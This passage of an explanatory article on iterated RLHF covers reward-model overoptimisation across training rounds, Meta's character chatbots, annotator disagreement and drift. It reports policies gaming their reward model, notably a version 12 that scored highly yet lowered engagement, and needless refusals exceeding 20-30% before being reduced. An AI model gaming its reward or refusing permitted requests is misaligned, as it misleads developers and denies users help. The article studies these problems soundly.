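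Some of the benefit of another round doesn't require new labels. A reward model that can't fit every answer fits best where it has the most data, which at first means the starting policy's answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that even unlimited labels on those answers may therefore not lead to the best policy. Its method gives more weight to old comparisons whose answers the current policy would be likely to produce, and refits the reward model several times during training. With this method, the policy reached a higher final reward on the same data. This is worth trying before paying for another round, but reweighting can't help with kinds of answer that the old data don't contain.

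### Four rounds with an annotator that never changes

Wolf and colleagues ran the most direct test of how repeated training rounds affect results. Their policy had 410 million parameters, and their main reward models had 70 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters, the "gold model", served as the annotator. In each of four rounds, the team collected labels on answers to 1,000 instructions. They varied how they combined data, reward models and policies across rounds, and usually repeated each experiment with eight random seeds.

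They compared training the reward model on only the newest labels, on an equal-sized sample from all rounds, and on every label so far. Using every label worked best, probably in part because it gave the reward model about four times as much data by the fourth round. But the two methods that kept the amount of data constant also did much better in the fourth round than in the first. The newest-only method is close to Anthropic's equal-data test, but without the rejection-sampled answers that complicated that test. The number of labels stayed the same, the policy restarted from the same point, and only the answers changed.

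The improvement was clearest far from the starting policy. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those distances under all three methods.

Combining reward models mattered less. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, taking the lowest score, and averaging the models' parameters. With the small reward models, none of these clearly beat using the latest one. With 160-million-parameter reward models, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score had by the fourth round come close to pooling the labels, but both require running every old reward model during training.

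The starting policy made the greatest difference to whether a bad round did lasting damage. Restarting from the original policy each round was the most reliable method, and continuing from the latest policy was the least reliable. Policies that continued from the latest one overoptimised again in the second round, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Policies that restarted kept improving with the same method of selecting data. Starting each round partway between the last round's starting point and its result also gave steady improvement, especially with larger reward models, but it didn't match restarting and couldn't repair runs that had overoptimised badly.

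An overoptimised policy tends to give very similar answers, so the next round has little variation to learn from. Each new penalty also measures distance from the previous round's policy, so the total distance from the original keeps growing. Restarting from the original discards the last policy's training but keeps what the reward model learned from the labels. However, every policy then has to cover the whole distance from the original again, which may limit how far it can improve.

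Most methods gained little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. By then the reward model's average score was much closer to the gold score. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two scores, because a few badly overrated answers can strongly affect a policy trained to maximise the score. In every round, the distributions diverged again once the policy had changed enough. These results come from small models and 1,000 instructions per round, so they don't establish three rounds as a general limit.

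Repeated rounds of training may also never produce a stable reward model. A reward model is stable if a developer can train a policy against it, collect new labels on that policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and get the same one back. Wolf and colleagues point to a known condition for reaching stability, which is that small changes in the reward model must cause only small changes in the policy's answers. Reinforcement learning often breaks this condition because a slight change in score can change which answer scores highest.

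The gold model would give the same pair of answers the same label in every round, so the simulation has no annotator drift. A label from the first round is as valid as one from the fourth, and pooling labels across rounds has no disadvantage except the extra computation. If annotators had changed their standards, the old labels would contradict the new ones, and researchers would have to decide how much weight to give the old ones. The advice to restart the policy is safer because it doesn't depend on old labels still being right.

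### When retraining feeds the error

More rounds can also make the policy worse even when the labels are accurate. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) examines this problem when the reward model is too simple to represent what people want. The policy moves towards answers that the reward model overrates, so the next labels concentrate on those answers. Retraining the reward model on them may correct some scores but distort others, because it can't fit everything, and the policy moves again. In a small simulation with a known best answer, the policy under standard training first approached that answer and then drifted away from it. A larger reward model reduced the problem considerably.

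The reason, they argue, is that standard training treats the reward model as fixed, although the policy's answers will soon help to retrain it. A policy that took this into account would maximise

r(x, y) + g · I(x, y)

Here I(x, y) is the shift in the reward model's parameters that would result if answer y counted for more in the next retraining, and g is the direction in which changing those parameters would raise the policy's average reward. In a simplified version, the added term is proportional to −(r − U), where U is the answer's true value. An overrated answer therefore receives a penalty before the reward model has learned to score it lower.

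A developer doesn't know U, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the error from how the latest retraining changed the reward model. If retraining lowered an answer's score, the old score was probably too high, so the method penalizes similar answers. They tried this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with another model supplying the labels. An automated judge preferred their method in 242 cases and standard training in 201, with 374 ties. A version with direct access to the source of the labels did much better, winning 440 to 256. The practical version has only a slight advantage so far. Both versions also depend on accurate labels. If annotators overrate an answer, U is too high, and the penalty shrinks or turns into a bonus.

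### Eight releases to the public

Results from Meta's character chatbots look better than the simulations would suggest. Nie and colleagues report that seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased breadth and depth of engagement in week-long A/B tests. Version 11 raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%, and version 14 raised them by 8.8% and 11.2%. These are late rounds, and there is no sign that the gains ended after three rounds.

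Meta's loop differs from the simulation in ways that could keep it improving. The users and their conversations kept changing, so there was always something new to learn. The releases also included more than new labels. Version 9 let users ask for images, which raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. Version 10 began offering images unprompted, which contributed to a further 2.1%. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm from an online form of DPO to GRPO added 1.5% in a separate test. The A/B results show that Meta kept improving the product, but not how much of the improvement came from another round of preference labels.

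One experiment isolates the effect of fresh prompts much better. The team trained one copy of a starting model on prompts from the latest model's conversations and another copy on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth in a live test. This fits the coverage argument, since the policy was trained on the situations it would meet in use. However, the older prompts came from a period when users may have wanted different things, so some of the gain may come from keeping up with changes in what users want.

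Reward models also became outdated quickly. The one trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators on 72.5% of that month's comparisons from finished conversations, but on only 56% to 58% of those from October, November and December. On comparisons from live chats with annotators, agreement fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, which is about chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored much of the accuracy. Without the new labels, a developer would have trained the policy on a score that barely matched annotators' current choices.

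The cause of that decline is harder to establish, because the answers, prompts and product all changed between batches, and annotators may have changed too. The December reward model, trained on all the data, predicted September's labels slightly better than the September model did, which is some evidence that annotators' standards did not completely reverse. Nie and colleagues credit this result to keeping the annotation guidelines consistent. But gradual drift remains possible, because a large reward model can learn one standard for old kinds of answer and another for new ones.

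### The version that scored too well

Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model scored its reply above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, whereas the figure for successful versions was usually between 50% and 65%. On internal traffic, from conversations with annotators and staff, the figure was only 43.7%. The public's response was closer to the internal result, with breadth rising by a negligible 0.05% and depth falling by 2.9%.

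This is overoptimisation in a real product. The policy had learned to produce replies that scored well on one set of conversations without becoming more engaging to the people in them. Meta's measurements also showed that it used far more emojis than earlier versions. Emojis can't be the whole explanation, because their use had already jumped in version 11, one of the most successful releases.

Version 12 prompted Meta's 65% warning level. The team then aimed for a win rate of about 60% and began to watch for a gap in win rate between the two kinds of traffic. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits and raised engagement again. This is weak evidence for the exact threshold, because there were only one failure and three successes, and the team changed its data and annotation guidelines at the same time. Another company's reward model might become unreliable at 58% or 75%. The gap between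 the two win rates may be a more useful signal, because it doesn't depend on choosing the right threshold.

Even where engagement rose, people may not have wanted the extra chatting on reflection. Someone who stays up late talking to a character and regrets it the next morning raises both breadth and depth, while someone who gets what they wanted in one short exchange may lower depth. A week of extra use could also come from curiosity about a new feature, or from flattery, which people may enjoy without thinking it good for them.

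Other measurements are easier to read as improvements. In test chats, the share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Needless refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%. People were now more likely to get the character or answer they had asked for. To find out whether they also endorse the extra time they spend, a developer could ask them some weeks later whether they were glad of it and compare answers across versions.

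### What gets lost between rounds

A new policy can be better on average but lose a skill, as Llama 2's third version did with rhyming. Meta reported that training on the best answers from all earlier versions helped considerably, but it published no figures.

Training each version only on answers from the one before, as Meta had done until then, makes small losses add up. If each version produces only 80% as many good rhymes as the one before, about half are left after three rounds, and each new version has fewer examples from which to relearn the skill. Including old answers in the training data helps because they give the policy examples of things it may no longer do on its own. Old preference labels help in a different way, by teaching the reward model what people like.

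CharacterFlywheel restarts from the original model for each version, which prevents one version from inheriting another's losses. It also mixes in some of Llama 3.1's original training data to protect general skills. Even so, version 7 scored lower than the Llama 3 model of the same size, with 50.5% against 68.0% on a difficult mathematics test and 66.6% against 86.0% on a coding test. Scores on most tests were stable or rising from version 2 to version 7, so the gaps came mainly from training each version for engagement rather than from forgetting that built up across versions.

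Bad habits can pass from one version of the policy to the next through the conversations used in training, even when the policy restarts. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so that it couldn't reward their use. The policy's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it was copying the style of the training conversations, which contain replies from earlier models. The team now cleans up the prompts as well as monitoring the reward.

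Losses of this kind are easy to miss. If one prompt in a hundred asks for a poem, a policy can become much worse at rhyming while its average reward hardly changes. Meta found the problem in Llama 2 by examining the model's writing. For the chatbots, it tracked the rate of needless refusals in every version. The rate exceeded 30% on internal traffic around versions 5 and 6, and Meta brought it down over the following rounds.

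## Why do annotators disagree, and what does a model learn from their average?

Every round of training depends on labels from people who often disagree. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers judged the same 320 or so comparisons and agreed about 63% of the time. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this agreement poor by the standards of similar projects. The company had mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, in the hope that varied judgements would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked set. The sample may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

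### How much agreement is there beyond chance?

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so 63% is closer to guesswork than it looks. Statisticians usually correct for this with

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the agreement they observe and p_e is the agreement they would expect by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0. If annotators pick the first and second answers equally often, p_e is 50%, and 63% agreement gives a κ of 0.26.

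Other projects have measured agreement on different tasks. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), annotators chose the better of two summaries. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank several answers to each prompt. Zhang, Wang and colleagues studied two public datasets in *Diverging Preferences* (2025): MultiPref, which has four annotators for each pair of answers, and HelpSteer2, which has three to five.

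The recent figures for experts come from mental health. For OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians judged whether the model's answers to people in distress were desirable. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot answers on eight qualities. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a safety test in which clinicians rate simulated conversations against a detailed rubric.

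| Annotators | Task | Raw agreement | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers | Choose the better chat reply | 63% | 0.26 |
| Summary annotators | Choose the better summary | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT annotators | Rank answers to a prompt | 73% | 0.45 |
| MultiPref annotators | Choose the better answer and say by how much | – | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2 annotators | Score each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5 | – | 0.39 |
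| OpenAI's clinicians | Call an answer desirable or undesirable | 71–77% | Unknown |
| Three psychiatrists | Rate answers from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | – | 0.09–0.30 |
| VERA-MH clinicians | Apply a detailed safety rubric | – | 0.77 |

The figures of 0.26, 0.44 and 0.45 are estimates that assume annotators would agree 50% of the time by chance. The MultiPref and HelpSteer2 figures use a version of κ that counts large disagreements more heavily. The psychiatrists' figures are intraclass correlations, which estimate how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. Because the rows use different measures, small gaps between them mean little. Still, the table gives no reason to expect expertise alone to increase agreement.

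OpenAI describes its clinicians' 71–77% agreement as fair, but how far that exceeds chance depends on how often they called an answer desirable. If they did so half the time, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.42 to 0.54. If they did so 80% of the time, two clinicians answering at random in those proportions would agree on 68% of answers, and κ would be only 0.09 to 0.28. OpenAI didn't report the actual percentage of desirable ratings in its announcement.

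The psychiatrists' low scores partly reflect strictness. One of them gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for how well the chatbot stated its limits, while another spread the ratings over 3, 4 and 5. In a comparison task, a consistently low mark would cancel out, because both answers would receive it. But the three also disagreed about how the qualities related to one another, and differences of that kind can reverse which answer a rater prefers. Ratings of empathy and of boundaries had a correlation of 0.90 for one psychiatrist and 0.05 for the strict one.

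The rubric probably explains part of the much higher agreement in VERA-MH. Its developers had narrowed the questions and put them in a fixed order, whereas the psychiatrists graded broad qualities after a 90-minute training session. The tasks and statistics also differ, so the comparison can't show how much the rubric helped. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which validated the VERA-MH ratings, acknowledges that clinicians may struggle to agree in a field without universal standards. A narrow rubric can produce agreement because its developers have already made the difficult choices, but those choices may be wrong.

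Agreement also depends on which answers people compare. In the summary project, researchers agreed with one another about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same trained policy, and about 80% when they compared a simpler model's summary with a human one. Agreement may therefore fall as the policy improves over the rounds, even if everyone's standards stay the same.

### What do people disagree about?

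Zhang and colleagues looked for pairs on which annotators had chosen different answers, leaving out those where every preference was slight or a tie. The pairs they kept made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They read samples of these pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
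| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and garbled output | 14% | 24% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because of the model's limits | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because disagreement over a pair can have several causes. Sorting the pairs involved judgement. When three of the researchers independently classified the same new examples, their κ was just under 0.6. The researchers also worked from the answers and labels, so they had to infer the reasons for each annotator's choice.

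Differences in taste are the largest source of disagreement in both datasets. For example, one model wrote 356 words on whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and another wrote 53. Some people want the considerations laid out, and others want a quick reply. Earlier research found that annotators favour longer answers on average, but a policy that learns this will also give long answers to people who dislike them.

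When a prompt is unclear, annotators may disagree about what the task is even if they agree about quality. One person wrote, "Pretend you are a postgresql server." One answer described the database software in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. A model could find out which reading this person meant by asking, whereas more labels would only show which reading is more common. But automated tests may penalise models for asking. Zhang and colleagues examined unclear prompts in WildBench, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, and found six cases where a model had asked for clarification, five of which it lost.

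Annotators may also disagree because their instructions are unclear. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean comforting. Both may apply their own meaning consistently for months, so checking each person's labels against their earlier ones would not reveal the problem. A developer would have to ask them how they interpreted the word.

Annotators who all understand the question can still disagree because they rank values differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user who feels tired and can't concentrate. One reply urges the person to see a doctor, another offers reassurance, and a third lists possible illnesses, including a brain tumour. Annotators may all want the chatbot to be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety, but choose different replies because they prioritise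 different aims. The label records only the chosen reply, not the aim behind the choice. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues also found that annotators often used their discretion in choosing between replies arbitrarily, so some unexplained choices did not reflect a considered ranking of principles.

Jafari and colleagues interviewed the psychiatrists after the ratings were complete. One looked first for anything that could hurt the user, and was fairly lenient with answers that passed this test. Another worried that a safe but cold answer would make someone close the chat and never seek help. The strictest wanted the chatbot to remind users that it was an AI and not a professional, because the chatbot couldn't know how isolated they were or what help was available to them. The most lenient thought it was enough for the chatbot to recommend professional care and not claim to provide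 therapy.

This explains why the strictest evaluator gave a 2 for boundaries to 163 of the 170 answers that the most lenient had given a 4. Averaging their marks gives a 3, which neither of them chose. The three disagreed more about answers to people at risk of suicide than about answers concerning attention-deficit disorder, for which evaluators have less guidance. A study of three people can't show how common each outlook is among psychiatrists, but it shows that psychiatrists with shared training and a shared rubric can still apply different standards, even where mistakes could be fatal.

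Some disagreement is error. Annotators overlook false statements, or notice them but differ over how serious they are. When researchers on the summary project discussed comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%. They probably pointed out details that others had missed, though some may have deferred to a confident colleague.

Taking a majority vote makes labels more predictable whether the minority made a mistake or had a different preference, so a benefit from extra annotators isn't necessarily evidence of error. In the same project, taking the majority label of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Sincere disagreement could produce a similar gain. If 83% of people sincerely preferred one summary in each pair and 17% preferred the other, two people chosen at random would agree 72% of the time, and the majority of three would agree with a fourth person about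 78% of the time.

### Do annotators always have a preference?

People sometimes answer a question without having a view on it. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that, on several political issues, survey respondents' answers were only weakly related to their earlier answers. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels used in preference learning have the same problem. They distinguish answers with no opinion behind them from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference still carries some information, but it may not apply to a slightly different question.

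To look for such answers, the researchers used two datasets in which people gave scores from 0 to 100. People scored chatbot replies in PRISM and the harmfulness of prompts in PluriHarms. Software found pairs of items with similar meanings that the same person had scored, and the researchers counted a pair as inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms.

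In 44 of the PRISM cases, the person had scored exactly the same reply to the same prompt from the same model more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps seeing it as balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as having no opinion behind them, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as failures of the rating process and 1 as a real but unsettled view.

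Those numbers cover only cases the researchers had already selected for inconsistency, so they don't mean that 57% of all labels reflect no opinion. The classification also relied partly on content. Wildly different scores for a greeting counted as no opinion because a greeting gives people little to have an opinion about. Carelessness could produce the same scores, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the inconsistencies persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely to explain all of them.

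The PluriHarms test included three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent apart from their wording. On those pairs, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a more technically worded version. That person may have invented a preference on the spot, or may have known too little about reactors to recognise the second request as dangerous.

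Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more lenient. The more consistent half gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a person's inconsistency and their average harm score was −0.65. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistency were only random error around a shared view, removing these people would have reduced noise without shifting the results in one direction.

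However, the scale may partly explain the link. Someone who scores every prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who uses the whole range has many more chances to differ by 15 points. A person who considers the details of each request may also look less consistent than one who applies a blanket rule. The filter could therefore favour strict or simple views over careful ones.

Filtering out inconsistent annotators might remove the views of a genuine minority, or even a majority. Suppose 55 of 100 annotators think a prompt is acceptable and 45 think it is harmful. If the filter removes 18 people from the first group and 7 from the second, "harmful" wins by 38 to 37. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter didn't obviously target a known group. But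 lenient annotators also share a view about harm, and the filter reduced their influence more than that of stricter annotators.

It would be safer to ask again when answers are inconsistent. A developer could repeat a small sample of items, let people answer that they have no preference, and check whether a filter changes the result before relying on it. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models. Repeated ratings will also differ if someone has changed their mind, so a single repeat can't distinguish an invented answer from annotator drift.

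### What does the average reward?

Suppose everyone has a firm opinion and never makes a mistake. Of the annotators, 60% rank answer A above B and B above C. The other 40% rank B above C and C above A. If a developer collects 100 comparisons of each pair, the expected results are:

- A beats B by 60 to 40.
- A beats C by 60 to 40.
- B beats C by 100 to 0.

Most annotators prefer A to B, and most prefer A to C, but a Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these labels ranks B first. The model's loss is lowest when its predicted total number of wins for each answer matches the actual total. If it predicts too few wins for B, raising B's score reduces the loss. A has 120 wins, B has 140 and C has 40, so the scores follow the order B, A, C. With A's score set to 0, B gets about 0.31 and C about −1.24. The fitted model therefore predicts that annotators will choose B over A 58% of the time, although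 60% of them choose A.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that this holds generally. With unlimited labels, evenly sampled pairs and a reward model that can give any answer any score, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. Voting theorists call this rule the Borda count.

B could be a reasonable winner, since it is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40% of annotators. But B wins because the loss function favours compromise over majority rule, which the developer never chose.

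The result also depends on which answers annotators see. In this example, A overtakes B once more than half of all comparisons are between A and B. That could easily happen in iterated training. Because people dislike C, training makes the policy produce it less often, and new comparisons are increasingly between A and B. A developer who trained only on the newest labels would then see the top answer change from B to A, even though the same annotators held the same views.

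Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term hidden context for anything that affects a label but that the reward model doesn't receive as input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the instructions they followed, and the date. The theorem therefore also applies when one person's preferences change from month to month, provided the training data don't include the date of each label.

Comparisons also don't show how much people care. In an example from the same paper, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users each lose one point of benefit from reading about the grants, while the other 20% each gain 20 points because they learn how to afford college. Including the information benefits students by 3.2 points on average,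 but a response that includes it loses 80% of the comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it has. But if the hidden context acts like random noise that affects every answer in the same way, Bradley-Terry training does rank answers by their average value under fairly mild conditions. The Pell Grant example doesn't fit this case because income affects the value of one particular kind of answer.

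The Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. In the A, B and C example, if just over a third of the 60% who favour A claimed to prefer C to B, B would lose enough wins over C for A to have the highest total. Paid annotators usually have little to gain from this and may not know which answers are competing. Users who want to change a product have more of a motive, particularly if they can coordinate.

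### Can a reward model keep the disagreement?

A Bradley-Terry reward model should give divisive pairs a small gap in score, though a small gap could also mean that annotators were indifferent. But Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models gave divisive pairs gaps much like those for pairs that people agreed on, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority choice.

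One alternative is to predict a distribution of scores for each answer. In the simplest version, the reward model gives an average, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, which measures how widely people's scores vary. It then predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If A's average is one point higher and both standard deviations are 0.5, the formula predicts that people will choose A 92% of the time. If the standard deviations are 2, the figure is 64%.

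Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's public preference data. Annotators had judged half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data didn't label which was which. The researchers then tested the model on jailbreak prompts, requests designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. A distributional model did worse, at 32.1%, when the researchers compared answers by average score, but its rate fell to 13.4% when they used the bottom 1% of each answer's predicted scores.

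The extra caution lowered accuracy on ordinary helpfulness labels only slightly, from 68.2% for the standard model to 66.2%. But the researchers tested only the reward models' choices, and a policy trained against such a reward might find other ways to exploit it. Caution also gives great weight to a few objectors, which may be right for medical advice but would be a poor way to choose a joke. An answer that 95% of people find excellent and 5% hate could lose to a dull one that nobody minds.

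Zhang and colleagues trained distributional models on all the labels for each pair, including ties and degrees of preference. They tested how well the models detected divisive pairs, using a measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. Standard Bradley-Terry models scored 0.46 on MultiPref and 0.48 on HelpSteer2. The new models scored 0.62 and 0.58, and predicted people's choices about as well as the standard ones. A version that used HelpSteer2's individual scores from 1 to 5 reached 0.65, but was slightly worse at predicting choices. These models could help a developer decide which pairs to send to more annotators, but they are too inaccurate to be relied on alone. They also need several labels per pair for training, and a wide distribution doesn't show who holds which view.

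Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group. With ten equal groups, each model would get a tenth of the labels, which under the scaling rule of Aouad and colleagues supports about 2.3 fewer units of KL divergence per policy. A developer must also record which group each annotator belongs to, decide which divisions matter, and find out which model to use for each new user. Even then, people within a group may disagree, as psychiatrists do when they rate answers.

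A developer who wants a single policy could protect the group that does worst:

maximise over π the smallest value of E[r_g(x, y)] across groups g

Under this rule, known as maximin, B would rank above both A and C in the earlier example if every group used the same three scores for its first, second and last choices. In general, though, maximin requires comparing rewards across groups, and Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Shifting one group's zero could therefore change which group looks worst off.

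Measuring each group's gain from a common starting policy would give the reward models a common zero but not a common scale. If members of one group choose the better answer 95% of the time, their reward model puts a gap of 2.9 points between the two answers. If members of another group have equally strong preferences but label carelessly and choose the better answer 60% of the time, the gap is 0.4. Maximin might then favour the second group because its labels are noisy. Maximin can also give a very small group a lot of influence, and that group's reward model will usually be the least accurate because it has the fewest labels.

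Personalisation goes further and adapts the reward to each user. It suits differences in taste, because giving one person short answers does no harm to someone who prefers long ones. It is less suited to conflicts over safety, since a user may want an answer that puts them or others at risk. It also needs personal data, and each user supplies few labels. If someone might give the same reply 10 one day and 100 another, a model fitted to a few of their ratings will mostly learn noise. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier work on personalised and distributional reward models relied on simulated disagreement, so good results there may not carry over to real people.

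The remedy should depend on why annotators disagree. If they prefer different answer lengths, a length setting might satisfy more people than an elaborate reward model. If they read an ambiguous request differently, the model can ask a clarifying question. If they disagree about facts, someone needs to check them. When their values conflict, the developer has to decide openly whose view should prevail, or publish a rule that applies to everyone, because any way of combining the labels favours some people over others.

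### How many people should label each pair?

Keeping disagreement in the data usually means paying several people to judge the same answers. Nie and colleagues tested whether this was worthwhile for Meta's character chatbots. For each pair of replies taken from user traffic, three annotators independently chose the more engaging one. The team made three training sets from these labels. The first contained only the pairs on which all three annotators agreed, the second included every label, even conflicting ones, and the third used one randomly chosen label for each pair.

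The team trained a pointwise reward model on each set, then measured accuracy on two sets of held-out pairs, one with a single random label per pair and one with only unanimous pairs.

| Training data | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new labels | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| All labels, including conflicts | 58.9% | 70.6% |
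| One random label per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% |

Single labels worked as well as unanimous ones for training. Random errors partly cancel out when a reward model learns from many pairs, so a developer with a fixed budget may do better to label three pairs once each than one pair three times. The choice of labels made a large difference in evaluation. Training on any of the three sets raised accuracy by about four points on unanimous pairs but hardly at all on the single-label test. The pairwise reward models gained 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels and at least 5 points on unanimous pairs.

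Noisy test labels hide progress because some of them mark a correct prediction as wrong. If a single label matches the consensus with probability q, a model whose agreement with the consensus rises by g points will gain only g(2q − 1) points when tested on single labels. When q is 65%, a four-point gain shows up as 1.2 points, which is easy to miss in a small test. A developer who judged each round by single labels could wrongly conclude that training had stopped helping.

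The unanimous test leaves out every pair people disagree about, so a reward model could improve on the test while becoming more one-sided on the other pairs. Some pairs will also be unanimous by luck, since three people choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time. Nie and colleagues caution that they studied engagement, which is subjective, and that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement in the training data too.

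## How and why do one annotator's standards change?

Annotators can come to disagree with their own earlier labels as well as with other people's. Exam boards have long faced this problem. A marker may take days to work through a pile of essays, and a candidate's grade shouldn't depend on where their essay was in the pile.

*Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (Wolfe, Moulder and Myford, 2001) describes several ways in which markers change. They may become harsher (primacy) or more lenient (recency), or give more scores near the middle of the scale (centrality) or near its ends (extremism). They may also become more accurate with practice or less accurate with fatigue. These changes affect preference labels in different ways.

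When an annotator grows harsher, the effect mostly cancels out if they compare two answers directly, but not if a developer builds pairs from scores given at different times. Suppose an annotator gives answer A 3 out of 5 in March. By June they have become a point stricter and give answer B a 3, though they would have given it a 4 in March. The two answers now look equally good. Growing harshness also directly affects yes-or-no judgments, such as whether an answer is harmful.

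An annotator who drifts towards the middle of the scale, choosing "slightly better" more often, still picks the same answers but seems to prefer them less strongly. Anthropic's 2022 project discarded the weakest preferences, so it would have got fewer usable labels from such an annotator.

Fatigue makes labels more random. If an annotator would choose answer A with probability P when fresh, but picks at random on a share ε of pairs when tired, the probability becomes

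(1 − ε) · P + ε / 2

A fresh annotator prefers an answer that is two points better 88% of the time. If fatigue makes the annotator choose at random in 30% of comparisons (ε = 30%), that falls to 77%, and a reward model fitted to those labels puts the answer only 1.2 points ahead. The better answer still scores higher, unless tired annotators also develop a habit such as choosing the longer answer. Practice has the opposite effect and widens the fitted gap.

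These categories leave out changes in priorities, which can reverse a comparison. Suppose answer A deserves 3 points for accuracy and 1 for warmth, while answer B deserves 1 for accuracy and 3 for warmth. An annotator who weights accuracy at 40% and warmth at 60% puts B ahead by 0.4 points. If those weights are swapped, A leads by 0.4, even though the annotator is no harsher and no more tired than before.

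Wolfe and colleagues tested their detection method, a statistical model of marking, on simulated marks. It was useful for finding moderate changes in harshness or in use of the scale, but it detected practice and fatigue effects more than half the time only when they were very large.

### How accuracy changes over hours and days

Accuracy is easiest to track when every item has a known right answer. In the CIFAR-10H dataset, 2,571 crowdworkers each sorted 200 photographs into ten categories, such as cats and trucks, with ten attention checks mixed in. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) compared each person's first 100 answers with their last 100. Average accuracy was 94.9%, but 18 people's accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points. Nine of them had passed the attention checks.

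The pattern varied from person to person:

- Annotator 454 was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. This person passed only six of the ten attention checks.
- Annotator 1004 passed nine checks, but their accuracy fell to about 15% somewhere around the 100th to 120th images before returning to its earlier level.
- Annotator 54 passed eight. Their accuracy improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered.

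Other people stayed accurate on the same images, so the images weren't simply getting harder. Chance is also unlikely to explain most of the cases. If everyone had a steady 95% chance of being right, only one or two people in a group this size would fall that far by luck, although less accurate annotators would fluctuate more.

Only 0.7% of annotators had large falls, but the task was short and easy. Comparing the two halves of a session can also miss or misrepresent drift. If annotator 1004's lapse had come 50 images earlier, the same test would have recorded an improvement. Preference labels usually have no answer key, so a developer would see only that this person's choices had become harder to predict for a while.

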